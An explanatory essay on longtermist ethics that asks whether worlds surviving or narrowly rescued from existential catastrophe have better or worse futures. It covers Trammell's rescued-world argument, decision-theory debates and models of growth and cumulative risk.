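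If no future is worse than nothing, the average value among surviving worlds can be at most 1/p times the average for all worlds, where p is the probability of survival. It reaches this limit when catastrophe strikes only worlds whose futures would have been worthless. With an 80% chance of survival, the limit is 1.25 times the average for all worlds, and the survivors' average in the example is 1.2 times.

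Repeated danger favors well-run worlds more strongly. After ten centuries at the same risks, about 82% of well-run worlds would remain, compared with less than 1% of badly run ones, and the average survivor's future would be worth nearly 19% as much as the best future. But this assumes that a well-run world stays well run for a thousand years.

We can also examine humanity's institutions directly. If competence is the only link between safety and value, and we already know how competent a civilization is, we learn nothing more about the value of its future from its survival. Moorhouse finds the direct evidence mixed. He sees no obvious course towards a total breakdown of good will or a narrowly prescriptive world government, but he can easily imagine a more reflective, cautious and cooperative civilization than ours. We would still learn something from surviving this century, because we don't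 know how our institutions will cope with dangers they haven't faced yet.

Moorhouse gives much more weight to the opposing consideration that a mostly great future may be very hard to reach, even for a civilization that survives. In one model he considers, the value of the future is the product of many independent factors. A civilization that scores 90% on nine factors and 1% on a tenth gets about 0.4% of the possible value. If the tenth factor is how people treat animals, a civilization could be excellent at preventing wars and pandemics and still miss nearly all of that value.

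Competence would help more if it improved all the factors together, and Moorhouse notes that most civilizations would flourish if the factors were correlated enough. He also describes how success could lead to more success. Good methods of inquiry help people find flaws in those methods, and institutions that create a little trust can use it to improve. But he thinks it most likely that only a tiny fraction of the futures in which a civilization like ours survives are mostly great.

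### Does work against extinction improve the future?

The same actions could also make extinction less likely and the future better. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that efforts to prevent extinction often make the world more coordinated, peaceful and stable. Most of the risk comes from technologies that would let a single actor start a disaster, such as by releasing a virus, so prevention requires many parties to cooperate. Broad efforts build that cooperation directly. Narrower ones, such as monitoring for new pathogens, can make countries feel less threatened by smaller attacks. People in a more stable world would probably make wiser decisions about powerful technologies and be less likely to end up in the worst futures, which Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect to involve war and arms races.

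Much of the work that reduces extinction risk also prevents disasters that would kill hundreds of millions of people without ending humanity. The survivors of such a disaster might compete for scarce resources and develop new technology recklessly. Their values might also be worse than ours. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the present is an unusually promising period of social progress, and since nobody fully understands what drives it, we can't count on it to resume after an interruption. They roughly estimate that preventing these disasters has about half the long-term impact of preventing extinction. They make an exception for AI systems whose goals conflict with ours, which they think are more likely to cause extinction than a partial collapse.

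If they are right, much of the work against extinction also has a positive trajectory impact, and an estimate that counts only its existential impact is too low. But they support this with plausible mechanisms and rough estimates, and nobody has measured the size of the effect. They also acknowledge that targeted projects, which tend to be more neglected, probably improve cooperation less than broad ones do.

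One published reply accepts that cooperation is good but questions whether this favours work against extinction. The most plausible ways to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale also involve cooperation. If cooperation is what lowers the risk of extinction, people who want cooperation could promote it directly. Similarly, the people best at preventing extinction will probably not be the best at preventing lesser disasters.

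The reply also disputes that a stable, cooperative civilization would be good. On moral views that give special weight to suffering, a civilization that spreads through space could be worse than none if enough of its inhabitants lived in misery, even if most of them were happy. Past moral progress offers limited reassurance. Someone in 1921 who expected it to prevent a great increase in the suffering humans cause would have been badly wrong, because factory farming came later. Artificial minds might get even less sympathy than animals do. A collapse would make it slightly less likely that a civilization ever spreads through space. Even so, the reply concludes that preventing the disasters most likely to damage cooperation is promising, because worse values could emerge afterwards.

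### If survivors converge on the best future

Some people expect a very strong correlation. Bostrom has suggested that "many sufficiently good future civilizations would over time asymptote to the optimal track". In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi take him to mean that a civilization good enough to achieve, say, 1% of the possible value will go on to achieve about 90%.

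They compare this to gravity, where a planet pulls in any object that passes a critical point but objects far enough away escape. Similarly, a civilization that passed some ethical threshold would enter a "basin of attraction" and move towards the best form of society, perhaps because its people would discover what is right and act on it. A civilization below the threshold would drift towards a future of almost no value.

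This would mean that the claim MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy is true. According to Dichotomy, futures fall into two tight clusters, one near zero value and the other at some high value, with little probability in between, and nothing we do can move the future outside them. If we can also shift probability from the lower cluster to the upper one, and the differences within each cluster are small compared with the gap between them, then any action that does close to the most good overall must also do close to the most to prevent existential catastrophe. Maxipok would then be a sound rule.

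Dichotomy would leave almost no room for a correlation between safety and value among survivors, because the value of surviving futures would hardly vary. If the futures in the lower cluster are close enough to worthless, they count as existential catastrophes, so every surviving future is in the upper cluster. Suppose all of these are worth between 90% and 100% of the best. With an 80% chance of survival, the expected value of the future then lies between 72% and 80% of the best, regardless of which worlds are safest.

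Competence would still matter, because it would affect which civilizations reach the upper cluster. Suppose competent civilizations have a 2% risk of extinction and, if they avoid it, a 90% chance of entering the basin. Incompetent ones have a 38% risk and a 10% chance. If the two kinds are equally common, about 47% of civilizations reach a near-best future, compared with 40% if avoiding extinction and entering the basin were independent. So under Dichotomy, the common cause affects the probability of survival, S, but no longer affects the average value of survivors, F.

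Dichotomy could also hold without convergence if value has a low upper limit. A society of a hundred billion free and wonderfully happy people might be close to that limit, so most surviving civilizations could come close without aiming for exactly the best outcome. But the limit has to fall within a narrow range, low enough for most surviving futures to approach it and high enough to be much better than the present. Even such a society could fall far below the limit if it also produced terrible things.

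### Why survivors might not converge

A world under a single immortal dictator shows the difficulty for the basin of attraction most clearly. MacAskill and Assadi point out that evolutionary pressure would not constrain such a person, so the form of society would depend mainly on what the dictator wanted. The dictator might learn what is good and not care. If learning it would create a desire to act on it, the dictator could choose not to learn. The regime might last a very long time, but its survival would be little evidence of its value.

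One reply is that people who care even slightly about doing good will do it once they are wealthy. Extra wealth adds less and less to a person's comfort, but saving a second life does as much good as saving the first, so someone rich enough should spend nearly all further wealth on others. But some selfish desires don't fade with wealth either. A person might want to live as long as possible, or to own as many galaxies as possible. Others might sincerely try to do good but be mistaken about what is good, and spend their wealth building endless temples to their god.

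Billionaires' current giving lends the reply little support. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse, puts their total wealth at about $16 trillion. A 5% return would yield $800 billion a year, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also doubt that better moral reasoning would bring everyone to the same view. If there are objective moral truths, most people will probably find them strange, and might accept them without wanting to act on them. If there are none, people who start from different values have little reason to end up agreeing. Two people might both conclude that only pleasure matters and still disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of mind produce them most efficiently. If only a narrow range of futures would be great, each would think that the other's ideal future wasted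 most of the possible value.

Present moral agreement is weak evidence against this. People agree about the importance of health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. Small differences in values can also lead people to want very different futures, even if they mostly agree now. Past moral progress is also an uncertain guide, because much of it came from oppressed groups speaking up for themselves, which the roughly 200 million chickens that people kill each day can't do.

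Even if some people find the right values, they may control only part of the future's resources. Different groups could settle different regions of space, so the future could achieve any share of the possible value, depending on how much territory each group held. Individuals could also divide their wealth between selfish and moral aims. Both kinds of division would produce the intermediate futures that Dichotomy rules out.

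Trade could reduce the loss from division. Suppose most people want a happy society of moderate size, while a minority wants as many happy lives as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave all the other reachable galaxies to the minority, and both would get nearly everything they want. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that if only a narrow range of futures would be mostly great, such bargains are the most likely way to reach one, though only under the right conditions. After considering these and related arguments, MacAskill raised his estimate of the average value of surviving futures from below 1% of the best future's value to between 5% and 10%. That is far below the near-best outcome that convergence would produce, and surviving futures could still differ greatly in value.

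### Survival by luck, stagnation or collapse

A civilization may also survive for reasons that have little to do with merit, such as luck. Its technology may stall before becoming more dangerous, a possibility Moorhouse takes seriously because we know humanity can survive at its current level of technology. A collapse may destroy the knowledge needed to build the most dangerous weapons, or a small group may seize power and suppress everything that threatens it.

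These cases matter more if survival was unlikely to begin with. Suppose that one world in ten suffers a collapse that halts dangerous technology, and that the collapsed worlds always survive. If the other worlds have an 80% chance of survival, collapsed worlds make up about 12% of the survivors. That share rises to about 92% if the others have only a 1% chance. The more pessimistic someone is about survival, the more they should expect the surviving worlds to be unusual ones.

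Unlikely survival also makes the surviving worlds more varied. In a simple model, each possible world is a point on a map, with the most probable worlds near the centre. Fatal and safe spots are scattered across the map, and each world shares the fate of the nearest spot. If most of the spots near the centre are fatal, the surviving worlds form small islands that may be far apart. For someone who expects advanced AI to destroy humanity, one island might include a world where governments responded to early warnings with unusual good sense. Another might include a world where governments started a nuclear war over something trivial, and the war stopped AI development. Giving governments more power over AI companies could improve the future in the first world and worsen it in the second. A large disruption like the war would probably also undo much of the earlier work to improve the future.

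Assuming that humanity survives can even change a person's moral beliefs. Suppose someone is unsure whether animals matter as much as humans, and whether anyone can build machines as intelligent as humans. Both questions may depend on whether humans are special in some deep way. If they are, animals probably matter less, and machines probably can't match us. Suppose also that such machines would probably destroy humanity. In one toy example with this structure, the person's credence that animals matter as much as humans falls from 59% to 34% on the assumption that humanity survives.

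The probabilities below produce such a fall, assuming that humanity has a 10% chance of survival if human-level machines are possible and is certain to survive if they are not.

| | Humans are special | Humans are not special |
|---|---|---|
| Initial probability | 30% | 70% |
| Animals matter as much as humans | 10% | 80% |
| Human-level machines are possible | 40% | 95% |
| Humanity survives | 64% | 14.5% |

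The initial credence that animals matter as much as humans is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 80%, or 59%. The chance of survival if humans are special is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 100%, or 64%, and the same calculation gives 14.5% if they are not. Survival is over four times as likely if humans are special, so assuming survival raises the probability that humans are special from 30% to 65.4%. The credence that animals matter as much as humans then falls to 0.654 × 10% + 0.346 × 80%, or about 34%.

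When the person estimates how good the surviving futures are, they should therefore use a probability of 34%, instead of 59%, that animals have equal moral weight. A future with many suffering animals will then count as less bad. The size of the change depends on the assumed link between the two beliefs. A person who saw no connection between the moral weight of animals and the limits of machines would have no reason to change their moral view.

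Even when survival is unlikely, the worlds that survive can be ordinary ones. Suppose that humanity's fate depends entirely on the random numbers with which developers start training one AI system, and that only 1% of the possible draws are safe. Nearly all the survivors are then ordinary worlds that happened to get a safe draw. Their survival is no evidence of how competent they are or whether animals matter. But this holds only if the whole danger depends on one isolated accident. If survival is unlikely for broader reasons, such as reckless competition or weak government, most survivors will probably differ from ordinary worlds in broader ways too.

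### Is survival good at all?

Survivors could be better than average and still not be good. Mogensen quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who believed that our descendants "might" make the future very good, and remarks that this falls far short of saying that they will. He makes a similar point about Ord's description of what humanity could achieve if it gets through its present dangers. A pessimist could agree that humanity has this potential and still expect people to waste it. The common-cause argument is a partial answer to the pessimist because it gives a reason to think that survivors will also be better at using their potential.

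But competent people can also be better at causing harm. Mogensen cites two philosophers, Paul Taylor and Todd May. Taylor wrote that the rest of the living world would most likely greet human extinction with a hearty "Good riddance!", and May thinks that the way humans torment animals is a reason to take seriously the idea that extinction would be desirable. If harm to animals outweighs the benefits to people, a civilization that is better at protecting itself and increasing its wealth could have a worse future than a weaker one, and competence would make safety and value negatively correlated.

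Brauner and Grosse-Holz modelled a future in which today's humans, farmed animals and wild animals spread through space. Total welfare was positive when they weighted each being by its number of neurons, but negative when they used the square root of that number, which gives small animals much more weight. They have low confidence in many of the model's assumptions.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz rely more on an argument about what people in the future will want. Some will value the same things as we do, and others will value things we are indifferent to, but very few will want exactly what we think is bad. If people can shape the world as they wish, the future should therefore be good on average. But Brauner and Grosse-Holz recognise that indifference can cause enormous harm. Farmers, for example, developed intensive methods to supply meat, with no wish to hurt animals. They also put little weight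 on the idea that we should preserve humanity so that wiser descendants can decide whether to settle space, because in the worst futures indifferent or malicious people would make that decision.

Other animals may survive if humans go extinct. Mogensen notes that an engineered pandemic would probably leave most of them alive, because diseases do not pass easily between distantly related species. On Ord's estimates, such pandemics account for about a fifth of the total existential risk this century. To judge the value of human survival in these cases, we have to compare a future with humans to one in which wild animals live on without them.

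It is also unclear which descendants should count as human. Mogensen considers a future in which no biological humans remain but billions of minds copied from human brains run on computers. He suggests that people who care mainly about which values govern the future might count even very alien descendants as human, if they became alien for the right reasons. Descendants who changed for bad reasons would then not count as survivors, so survival and good values would be correlated partly by definition.

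Mogensen takes the arguments for extinction seriously, but in a podcast interview with Qureshi and Wiblin, recorded in December 2025, he concluded that we should remain committed to humanity's survival.

His paper also raises the difficulty of working out what would have happened if a particular catastrophe had not ended humanity. When a bus kills a young woman, we usually compare her death with the long life she could have had. But in the history most similar to the real one, the bus might still have hit her, and she might have died of her injuries a few weeks later. Likewise, if a catastrophe had just failed to end humanity, the same cause might have ended it soon afterwards. Even if it did not, a civilization that barely escaped could have a much worse future than one that was never in danger.

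## Are worlds narrowly saved from catastrophe worse than average?

A catastrophe that humanity barely survives may leave ruined cities and few resources. But a world could have a poor future even if somebody prevented the catastrophe completely, because whatever made it likely might remain. A rescued world is one that would have suffered a catastrophe if a particular effort had not prevented it. The effort makes a difference only in rescued worlds, since in all others either no catastrophe was coming or the effort failed to stop it. Its value therefore depends on how good the futures of rescued worlds are.

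Trammell (2018) argued in *Which World Gets Saved* that worlds narrowly saved from catastrophe may be worse than average. He was responding to Bostrom's suggestion that maximizing the value of the future comes down to minimizing existential risk. Critics had already objected that the future might contain more pain than pleasure, or that improving institutions might do more good. Trammell added that even if the future is good on average, the futures that a particular effort saves may not be. When he raised this with MacAskill and Ord, both said they had not thought of it.

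### Peaceful and violent worlds

Trammell's example uses two hypotheses about how peaceful people can become. One, which he associates with the psychologist Steven Pinker, is that violence will keep declining until it disappears. The other is that some anger and impulsiveness will always remain and will keep causing fights, mass torture and world wars, however good conditions are.

An asteroid is as likely to hit a peaceful world as a violent one, so asteroid defence saves an average mix of the two. War is more likely in a violent world, so preventing war mostly saves violent worlds. Trammell suggests that someone who expects violent worlds to have terrible futures might support asteroid defence but oppose the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers.

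Suppose that a world has an 80% chance of being peaceful, with a future worth 100, and a 20% chance of being violent, with a future worth −100. The average future is worth 60. If an asteroid has a 1% chance of ending either kind of world, eliminating that risk is worth 0.6. Suppose also that war has a 1% chance of ending a peaceful world and a 30% chance of ending a violent one. Eliminating the risk of war gains 0.8 from the peaceful worlds it saves but loses 6 from the violent ones, for a net loss of 5.2. About 88% of the worlds saved from war are violent.

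Trammell compares the risk of war in a case like this to a fuse that turns off the lights before the family burns. With these probabilities and values, preventing war does harm whenever war is more than four times as likely in a violent world as in a peaceful one. But the calculation includes only the long-run future and leaves out the billions of people the war would kill.

The result also depends on the violent future being worse than nothing. If that future were worth 20 instead of −100, preventing war would be good, but a world rescued from war would be worth less on average (about 29) than a world rescued from an asteroid (84).

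### Damage and selection

A reader asked Trammell whether he was thinking of a civilization that narrowly survives a pandemic and then stalls in chaos. He replied that this was an extreme case of his point. A bunker full of canned beans saves humanity only after bombs have destroyed most of the world, so nobody would expect the future to go very well. But an effort that stops the bombs from falling also does less good than it seems. If that effort was what prevented a nuclear war, we probably live in a world more prone to nuclear war than we thought.

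These are two separate reasons for a poor future. The bunker's survivors inherit a damaged world. The world that avoided the war is undamaged, but its need for rescue is evidence that it is a worse kind of world.

Mogensen offers a way to set the damage aside. He follows the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who thinks that to judge how bad a death was, we should imagine that its cause was absent while keeping the person's earlier life as similar as possible. For the young woman killed by a bus, we imagine that there was no collision at all. Mogensen suggests treating human extinction the same way. This is harder for some dangers than for others. Imagining a future with no global warming, for instance, would mean altering too much of our actual history.

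But removing the immediate cause leaves the underlying danger in place. In McMahan's example, the woman absent-mindedly steps off the kerb. If we keep her earlier life the same, she will be just as absent-minded at the next road. Similarly, if we imagine that a nuclear war never started but keep the history that led up to it, the same governments still have the same weapons and quarrels.

### Well-run and badly run worlds

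MacAskill and Trammell give a numerical version of the argument in Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures*, using the earlier example of two equally likely kinds of world. The well-run kind has a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19% of the best feasible one. The badly run kind has a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. The two futures are worth 10% on average.

Imagine a hundred such worlds, fifty of each kind. If nobody intervenes, catastrophe strikes one well-run world and nineteen badly run ones. Now suppose that somebody's effort prevents all twenty catastrophes. Nineteen of the twenty rescued worlds are badly run, so if we learned that our own world was one of them, we should be 95% sure that it was badly run. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer:

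P(badly run | rescued) = (0.5 × 0.38) / (0.5 × 0.38 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.19/0.20 = 95%.

The expected value of a rescued world's future is therefore

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%.

Someone who expected each rescued world to have an average future, worth 10%, would overstate the value of the effort about fivefold.

The same correlation makes the worlds that survive unaided better than average, with futures worth about 12%. Before anyone intervenes, every world either survives or doesn't, and the overall average has to come out at 10%:

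0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 1.9% ≈ 10%.

If the worlds that survive without help are better than average, the worlds that catastrophe would have destroyed must be worse than average. So anyone who expects competence to make civilizations both safer and better should also expect that rescuing doomed worlds at random would save mostly poor ones.

An effort that cuts the risk by a twentieth in both kinds of world raises overall survival from 80% to 81%. Multiplying that increase by F, which is 12% for the survivors, gives about 0.120% of the value of the best feasible future. MacAskill and Assadi call this the effort's existential impact. But the effort mostly adds badly run worlds to the survivors, so its trajectory impact is about −0.101%, and the total gain is only 0.019%. Using F alone would therefore overstate the benefit more than sixfold.

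The true discount could be larger because, as MacAskill and Trammell point out, a world that needed rescuing once will probably face high risks in later centuries too. If the same two risks recur in each of the next nine centuries, and a world must survive them all to achieve its future, hardly any badly run world will do so. The rescued world's future is then worth about a tenth as much as an average world's, down from a fifth in the earlier calculation.

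A commenter on Trammell's post applied similar reasoning to bioterrorism. If spending on biological defences prevented human extinction, the world must contain somebody who wants to cause enormous harm and can. In that world, a defence against one biological technique may be less useful than measures that work against such people whatever technology they choose.

MacAskill and Trammell also note that a rescued future could be worse than nothing even if the average future is good, because very dangerous worlds may carry a greater risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. In their example, lowering the value of badly run worlds' futures from 1% to −2% would be enough to make the average rescued future worth −0.95%, while the average future would still be worth 8.5%.

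### The discount depends on how the effort works

The fivefold discount assumes that the effort prevents the same share of catastrophes in both kinds of world, so the effort removes nineteen times as much risk from a badly run world as from a well-run one. Other efforts could divide their benefits differently. Each effort in the table raises the overall probability of survival by one percentage point.

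| How the effort reduces risk | Cut in well-run worlds | Cut in badly run worlds | Average value of a rescued future |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the same proportion in both | 0.1 points | 1.9 points | 1.9% |
| By the same amount in both | 1 point | 1 point | 10% |
| Only in badly run worlds | 0 | 2 points | 1% |
| Only in well-run worlds | 2 points | 0 | 19% |

If an effort cuts risk by the same number of percentage points in every world, as the asteroid-warning telescope might, half of the rescued worlds are well run and no discount applies. An effort that works only in well-run worlds is worth nearly twice the simple estimate.

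The fourth row is plausible because many efforts need competent governments to carry them out. A new method for detecting pandemics does little good where officials ignore the warnings. Suppose such a method would prevent a tenth of catastrophes in well-run worlds and only a hundredth in badly run ones. About a third of the rescued worlds would then be well run, and the average rescued future would be worth 7.2%. Badly run worlds have more catastrophes to prevent but may also be harder to help, and the size of the discount depends on both.

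An effort can also prevent a catastrophe *by* making the world better. Trammell considers work far upstream of a catastrophe, such as making people more cooperative in general. If this work prevents a war, it does so because people became more cooperative, which is some evidence that the rescued world will have a good future. He makes the same point about persuading people to care about a wider range of beings. He expects that work to lower existential risk only if it does persuade people, so the worlds it saves will disproportionately be good ones.

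### When more dangerous worlds have more to gain

Some things that make a world dangerous could also make its future better. MacAskill and Trammell's example is the efficiency of the algorithms that run AI systems. Nobody knows how much a computer could achieve per operation with the best possible algorithms. If it could achieve a great deal, AI systems may become dangerously capable very quickly, which raises the risk that they take control from humanity. But a civilization that keeps control could also produce more value with each operation. A world rescued from an AI takeover is more likely to be one where highly efficient algorithms are possible, so its potential is higher than average.

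Suppose that efficient and inefficient algorithms are equally likely to be the best possible. With inefficient ones, the risk of takeover is 10% and a surviving future is worth 1 unit. With efficient ones, the risk is 30% and a surviving future is worth 10. Averaged across the two cases, a surviving future is worth 5.5. If an effort prevents the same proportion of takeovers in both cases, three-quarters of the rescued worlds have efficient algorithms, and the average rescued future is worth 7.75.

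This comparison requires measuring every future on the same scale. If we scored each world by the share of its own potential it achieved, we would ignore that the efficient world has ten times as much potential. MacAskill and Trammell therefore hold the best feasible future fixed when they compare rescued worlds with others.

Both effects could operate at once. Suppose a well-run world faces a 1% risk with inefficient algorithms and a 3% risk with efficient ones, while a badly run world faces risks of 19% and 57%. Each world achieves the same share of its potential as before, and efficient algorithms multiply that potential by ten. The efficient algorithms make the discount smaller, but a rescued future is still worth only a little over a quarter of the average if all four combinations are equally likely.

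Different numbers could change this result. MacAskill and Trammell think the argument that rescued worlds are badly run is the stronger of the two, mainly because they are unsure how closely algorithmic efficiency is linked to either risk or value, but they acknowledge that this is debatable. The link between bad government and a poor future is also uncertain, and they chose its strength in their example for illustration, without measuring it.

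### Does present danger predict a poor future?

Several readers of Trammell's post doubted that whatever makes a world dangerous now will still affect it in the distant future. One argued that a leader who would have started a nuclear war might have been reacting to an unusual situation, or been unlike most people. Even if most people share such tendencies, those tendencies may not be permanent. The social sciences are young, and over centuries people could learn to restrain violence far better, perhaps even by altering human biology. The commenter worried that relying too heavily on Trammell's argument would be like letting a child keep a gun because an accident would only show that the child was always going to be reckless.

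Trammell accepted this as a good reason not to put much weight on his nuclear example, but said that danger and value could also be connected through technology or many other things. The commenter replied that most of these depend on psychology, because people decide how to use technology and run institutions, and asked for examples that don't. Algorithmic efficiency seems to be one, because no change in people can alter the limit on what a computer can do with a given number of operations.

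Suppose that, in the example of well-run and badly run worlds, half of the surviving badly run worlds later reform and then have futures as good as those of well-run worlds. The average future is then worth 14.5% and the average rescued future about 10.5%, so the discount falls from fivefold to about 1.4-fold. But reform could come too late, because a badly run world might already have made permanent decisions, such as who will own other star systems.

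Another reader thought Trammell had misdescribed Pinker, who accepts that people have violent instincts and credits the decline in violence to trade, better social norms and the growing power of women. Trammell replied that his two hypotheses were about how far the decline can go. Society might approach perfect peace, or it might never do better than, say, one world war per century. If human behaviour is easy to change, we should be more confident in the peaceful hypothesis, but preventing war could still do harm. In the earlier example, it would do slight harm even if the probability of the peaceful hypothesis rose from 80% to 95%, because about 61% of the worlds rescued from war would still be violent.

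Another objection is that many catastrophes would be accidents. A nuclear war could begin with a false alarm, and such a war would be little evidence of how violent people are. Trammell answered that the Nuclear Threat Initiative still saves a disproportionate number of violent worlds if any of its work prevents deliberate attacks. But he conceded that its work might not be very different from deflecting asteroids. In the original 80% example, if accidents added nine percentage points to the risk of war in both kinds of world, preventing war would be good on balance.

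Accidents can still be evidence about competence. Well-run governments check their warning systems and give officials time to question an alarm, so they probably have fewer accidents than badly run ones. How much we can learn from a near-catastrophe therefore depends on its cause. *Focusing on Flourishing Even When Survival is Unlikely* makes a similar point about the evidence from survival. A single faulty computer chip may be bad luck, but a military that routinely ignores faults probably has broader problems.

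Another commenter questioned whether the long-run future's value varies much between worlds. On this view, we can mostly predict it from considerations that apply to every world. People seek what makes them happier, the amount of satisfaction that is physically possible may be enormous, and there is little reason to think that pain is easier to create than pleasure. We would then have little need to ask which world we are saving. For example, if well-run and badly run worlds had futures worth 11% and 9%, a rescued future would be worth 9.1% on average, and the discount would be only about a tenth.

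Trammell agreed that a full analysis might lead back to minimizing existential risk, but thought that doing the analysis was the better rule until somebody had done it. The commenter suggested that a few people could work on the philosophy while most tried to prevent catastrophes that would interrupt it, and Trammell agreed. The argument from broad considerations supports the claim that most futures are good more strongly than the claim that they are equally good. For example, two civilizations could both seek happiness, but one could produce a hundred times as much as the other.

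### Reasoning from the cases where an effort is decisive

In a 2022 comment, Lukas Gloor wondered whether it was "a bit fishy" to imagine only the worlds where one's contribution makes the difference. People don't normally know whether their efforts were decisive, and most efforts aren't.

But we get the same answer if we consider every world. An effort that cuts risk by a twentieth saves 0.1% of well-run worlds, with futures worth 19%, and 1.9% of badly run ones, with futures worth 1%. Since half of all worlds are of each kind, the expected gain is

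0.5 × 0.1% × 19% + 0.5 × 1.9% × 1% = 0.019%.

This equals one percentage point of survival multiplied by the 1.9% value of a rescued future. The calculation can consider only rescued worlds because the effort changes nothing in the others, and it doesn't require knowing which worlds are which.

Bidders at auctions use the same kind of reasoning. If several companies bid for an oil field of unknown size, the winner is probably the one that overestimated it most, so each should work out what the field would be worth *given that its own bid wins*. *The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1996) found something similar in elections. When some voters are unsure which candidate would be better for everyone, a less informed voter who is otherwise indifferent should abstain, even if voting takes no time or effort. A vote matters only if it changes the result, and an uninformed vote that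 does so may well have cancelled out a better-informed one.

The shortcut of considering only the rescued worlds fails when an effort has other effects. Suppose a treaty cuts the risk by a twentieth and also encourages trade, which raises the value of every surviving future by 0.1% of the best feasible one. The trade adds about 0.08% to the expected value of the future, four times as much as the rescues do, so the shortcut would miss most of the treaty's value.

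Gloor also wasn't sure that Trammell's reasoning had ever led him to a useful conclusion, though he often used it to compare efforts to improve the long-run future. The reasoning matters most when we are very uncertain what kind of world we live in, and that uncertainty makes it hard to do much good. He thought it might be more useful for choosing efforts that work well together. For example, research on making AI systems safe matters most in worlds where the problem is neither very easy nor hopeless. In those worlds, some developers would build dangerous systems without the research, so it may be worth combining it with work to make developers more careful.

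### Causal and evidential decision theory

Trammell also asks whether choosing to reduce existential risk should itself count as evidence about the future. If people willing to make sacrifices for future generations are more common in good worlds, then our making such a sacrifice is evidence that our world is good. The two main theories of rational choice differ on whether that evidence is a reason to make the sacrifice.

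*The Evidentialist's Wager*, by MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, illustrates the disagreement between causal and evidential decision theory with two boxes. Box A contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B contains ten doses if a very reliable predictor expected the chooser to take only B, and nothing if she expected the chooser to take both. Causal decision theory weights each outcome by the probability that the act will cause it. It recommends taking both boxes, because the choice can't change their contents and taking both always gives one more dose than taking only B. Evidential decision theory weights each outcome by its probability given that the chooser performs the act. It recommends taking only B, because people who do so nearly always find ten doses.

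Causal and evidential decision theory both accept the fivefold discount, which describes what the effort causes in each kind of world. They disagree only about whether choosing to make the effort should change our estimate of which kind we live in. According to Trammell, they can conflict if saving the world would do more harm than good on average but choosing to save it would be evidence of a good future. Evidential decision theory could then recommend the effort while causal decision theory rejected it.

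The version of the example in which badly run worlds have futures worth −2% meets the first condition. Cutting the risk by a twentieth in both kinds of world lowers the expected value of the future by about 0.01% of the best feasible one, so causal decision theory advises against it. If choosing the effort would also raise the agent's probability that the world is well run from 50% to 51%, and declining would leave it at 50%, the expected value given the effort is higher by about 0.19% of the best feasible future, so evidential decision theory recommends the effort. A rise of a twentieth of a percentage point would be enough for that recommendation.

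A causal decision theorist would call this effort a mistake, because it makes things slightly worse in expectation and cannot change whether the world was already well run. Gallow's *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* describes the usual complaint that evidential decision theory favours acts that bring good news even when they make the world worse.

The disagreement also extends to cases where the effort does no harm. One of Trammell's readers suggested that our choosing to restrain malicious people now is evidence that others will restrain them in future. Trammell declined to take a side, for fear of starting a big debate about decision theory. An evidential decision theorist could accept the suggestion and value the effort more highly. A causal decision theorist would count later restraint only if the present effort helped cause it, for example by founding an institution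 or setting a precedent.

MacAskill and colleagues argue that an altruist who is unsure which theory is right should usually follow evidential decision theory, even if the causal theory seems much more likely. The universe is probably so large that many similar people face similar choices. On the evidential theory, one person's choice is evidence about what all of them will do, so much more is at stake than on the causal theory, where the others make no difference. In the example above, someone who gave the evidential theory only a 10% chance of being right, and weighted the gains and losses accordingly, would still choose the effort. The argument requires a way to compare the stakes across the two theories, and not everyone agrees that people should hedge between theories at all.

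The result also depends on how much the agent learns from choosing. People who already know that they care about future generations, and how common that concern is around them, have taken most of that evidence into account before they decide. If they learn nothing new about the world from the choice itself, the same choice is best under both theories.

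## Does economic growth raise danger along with value?

In MacAskill and Trammell's example, efficient algorithms make a world both more dangerous and more valuable. Technology in general may do the same. It lets people live longer and consume more, but it has also given them nuclear weapons and the means to engineer viruses. If each advance adds to both value and danger, the best centuries will also be the most dangerous, and a civilization may destroy itself before it reaches most of the value it could have had. This argument for slowing down goes back at least to *The Limits to Growth*, the Club of Rome's 1972 report, and resurfaced in recent calls to pause AI development.

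But growth can raise the hazard rate without making it more likely that a catastrophe *ever* happens, because the second probability also depends on how long the danger lasts. If δ(t) is the hazard rate at time t, the probability that a civilization never suffers a catastrophe is

exp(−∫ δ(t) dt),

where the integral runs over all future time. The integral is the area under a graph of the hazard rate, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, call it cumulative risk.

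A society that faces a hazard of 0.1% per year for 200 years and then becomes safe has a cumulative risk of 0.2 and an 82% chance of survival. If faster growth doubles the hazard to 0.2% but ends the danger after 80 years, cumulative risk falls to 0.16 and the chance of survival rises to 85%. Until year 160, though, the society is less likely to have survived on the faster path. At year 80, for example, the chance is 85% on the faster path and 92% on the slower one. Because the hazard doubles, faster growth improves the final chance of survival only if it cuts the dangerous period by more than half. If the danger lasted 120 years on the faster path, the chance of survival would be only 79%.

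### Less time at each level of technology

Growth can shorten the danger simply by moving a society through it more quickly. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's first model, the hazard depends only on the level of technology, A. We can then add up the risk level by level instead of year by year. Each level contributes its hazard multiplied by the time the society spends there, so

cumulative risk = ∫ δ(A) / (speed at A) dA,

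where the speed is how fast technology is advancing when it reaches level A. Doubling the speed through some range of levels halves the risk from that range. The society still meets every danger, but it spends less time with each one.

Faster growth helps only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero. If it doesn't, cumulative risk is infinite and catastrophe is certain however fast the economy grows. So in this model, faster growth either raises the probability of survival or leaves it at zero. But the model gives no reason to expect advanced technology to be safe.

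It also assumes that everything affecting the hazard speeds up together. In an example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, the hazard is proportional to the level of technology, but protective policies and tools improve on their own schedule and divide the hazard by roughly the square of the time elapsed. If technology grows with the square root of time, cumulative risk is finite and the society may survive, but if it grows with time to the power of 1.5, cumulative risk is infinite and catastrophe is certain. For the same reason, speeding up vaccines while holding back the tools for engineering pathogens may lower risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research.

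### Why richer societies may buy more safety

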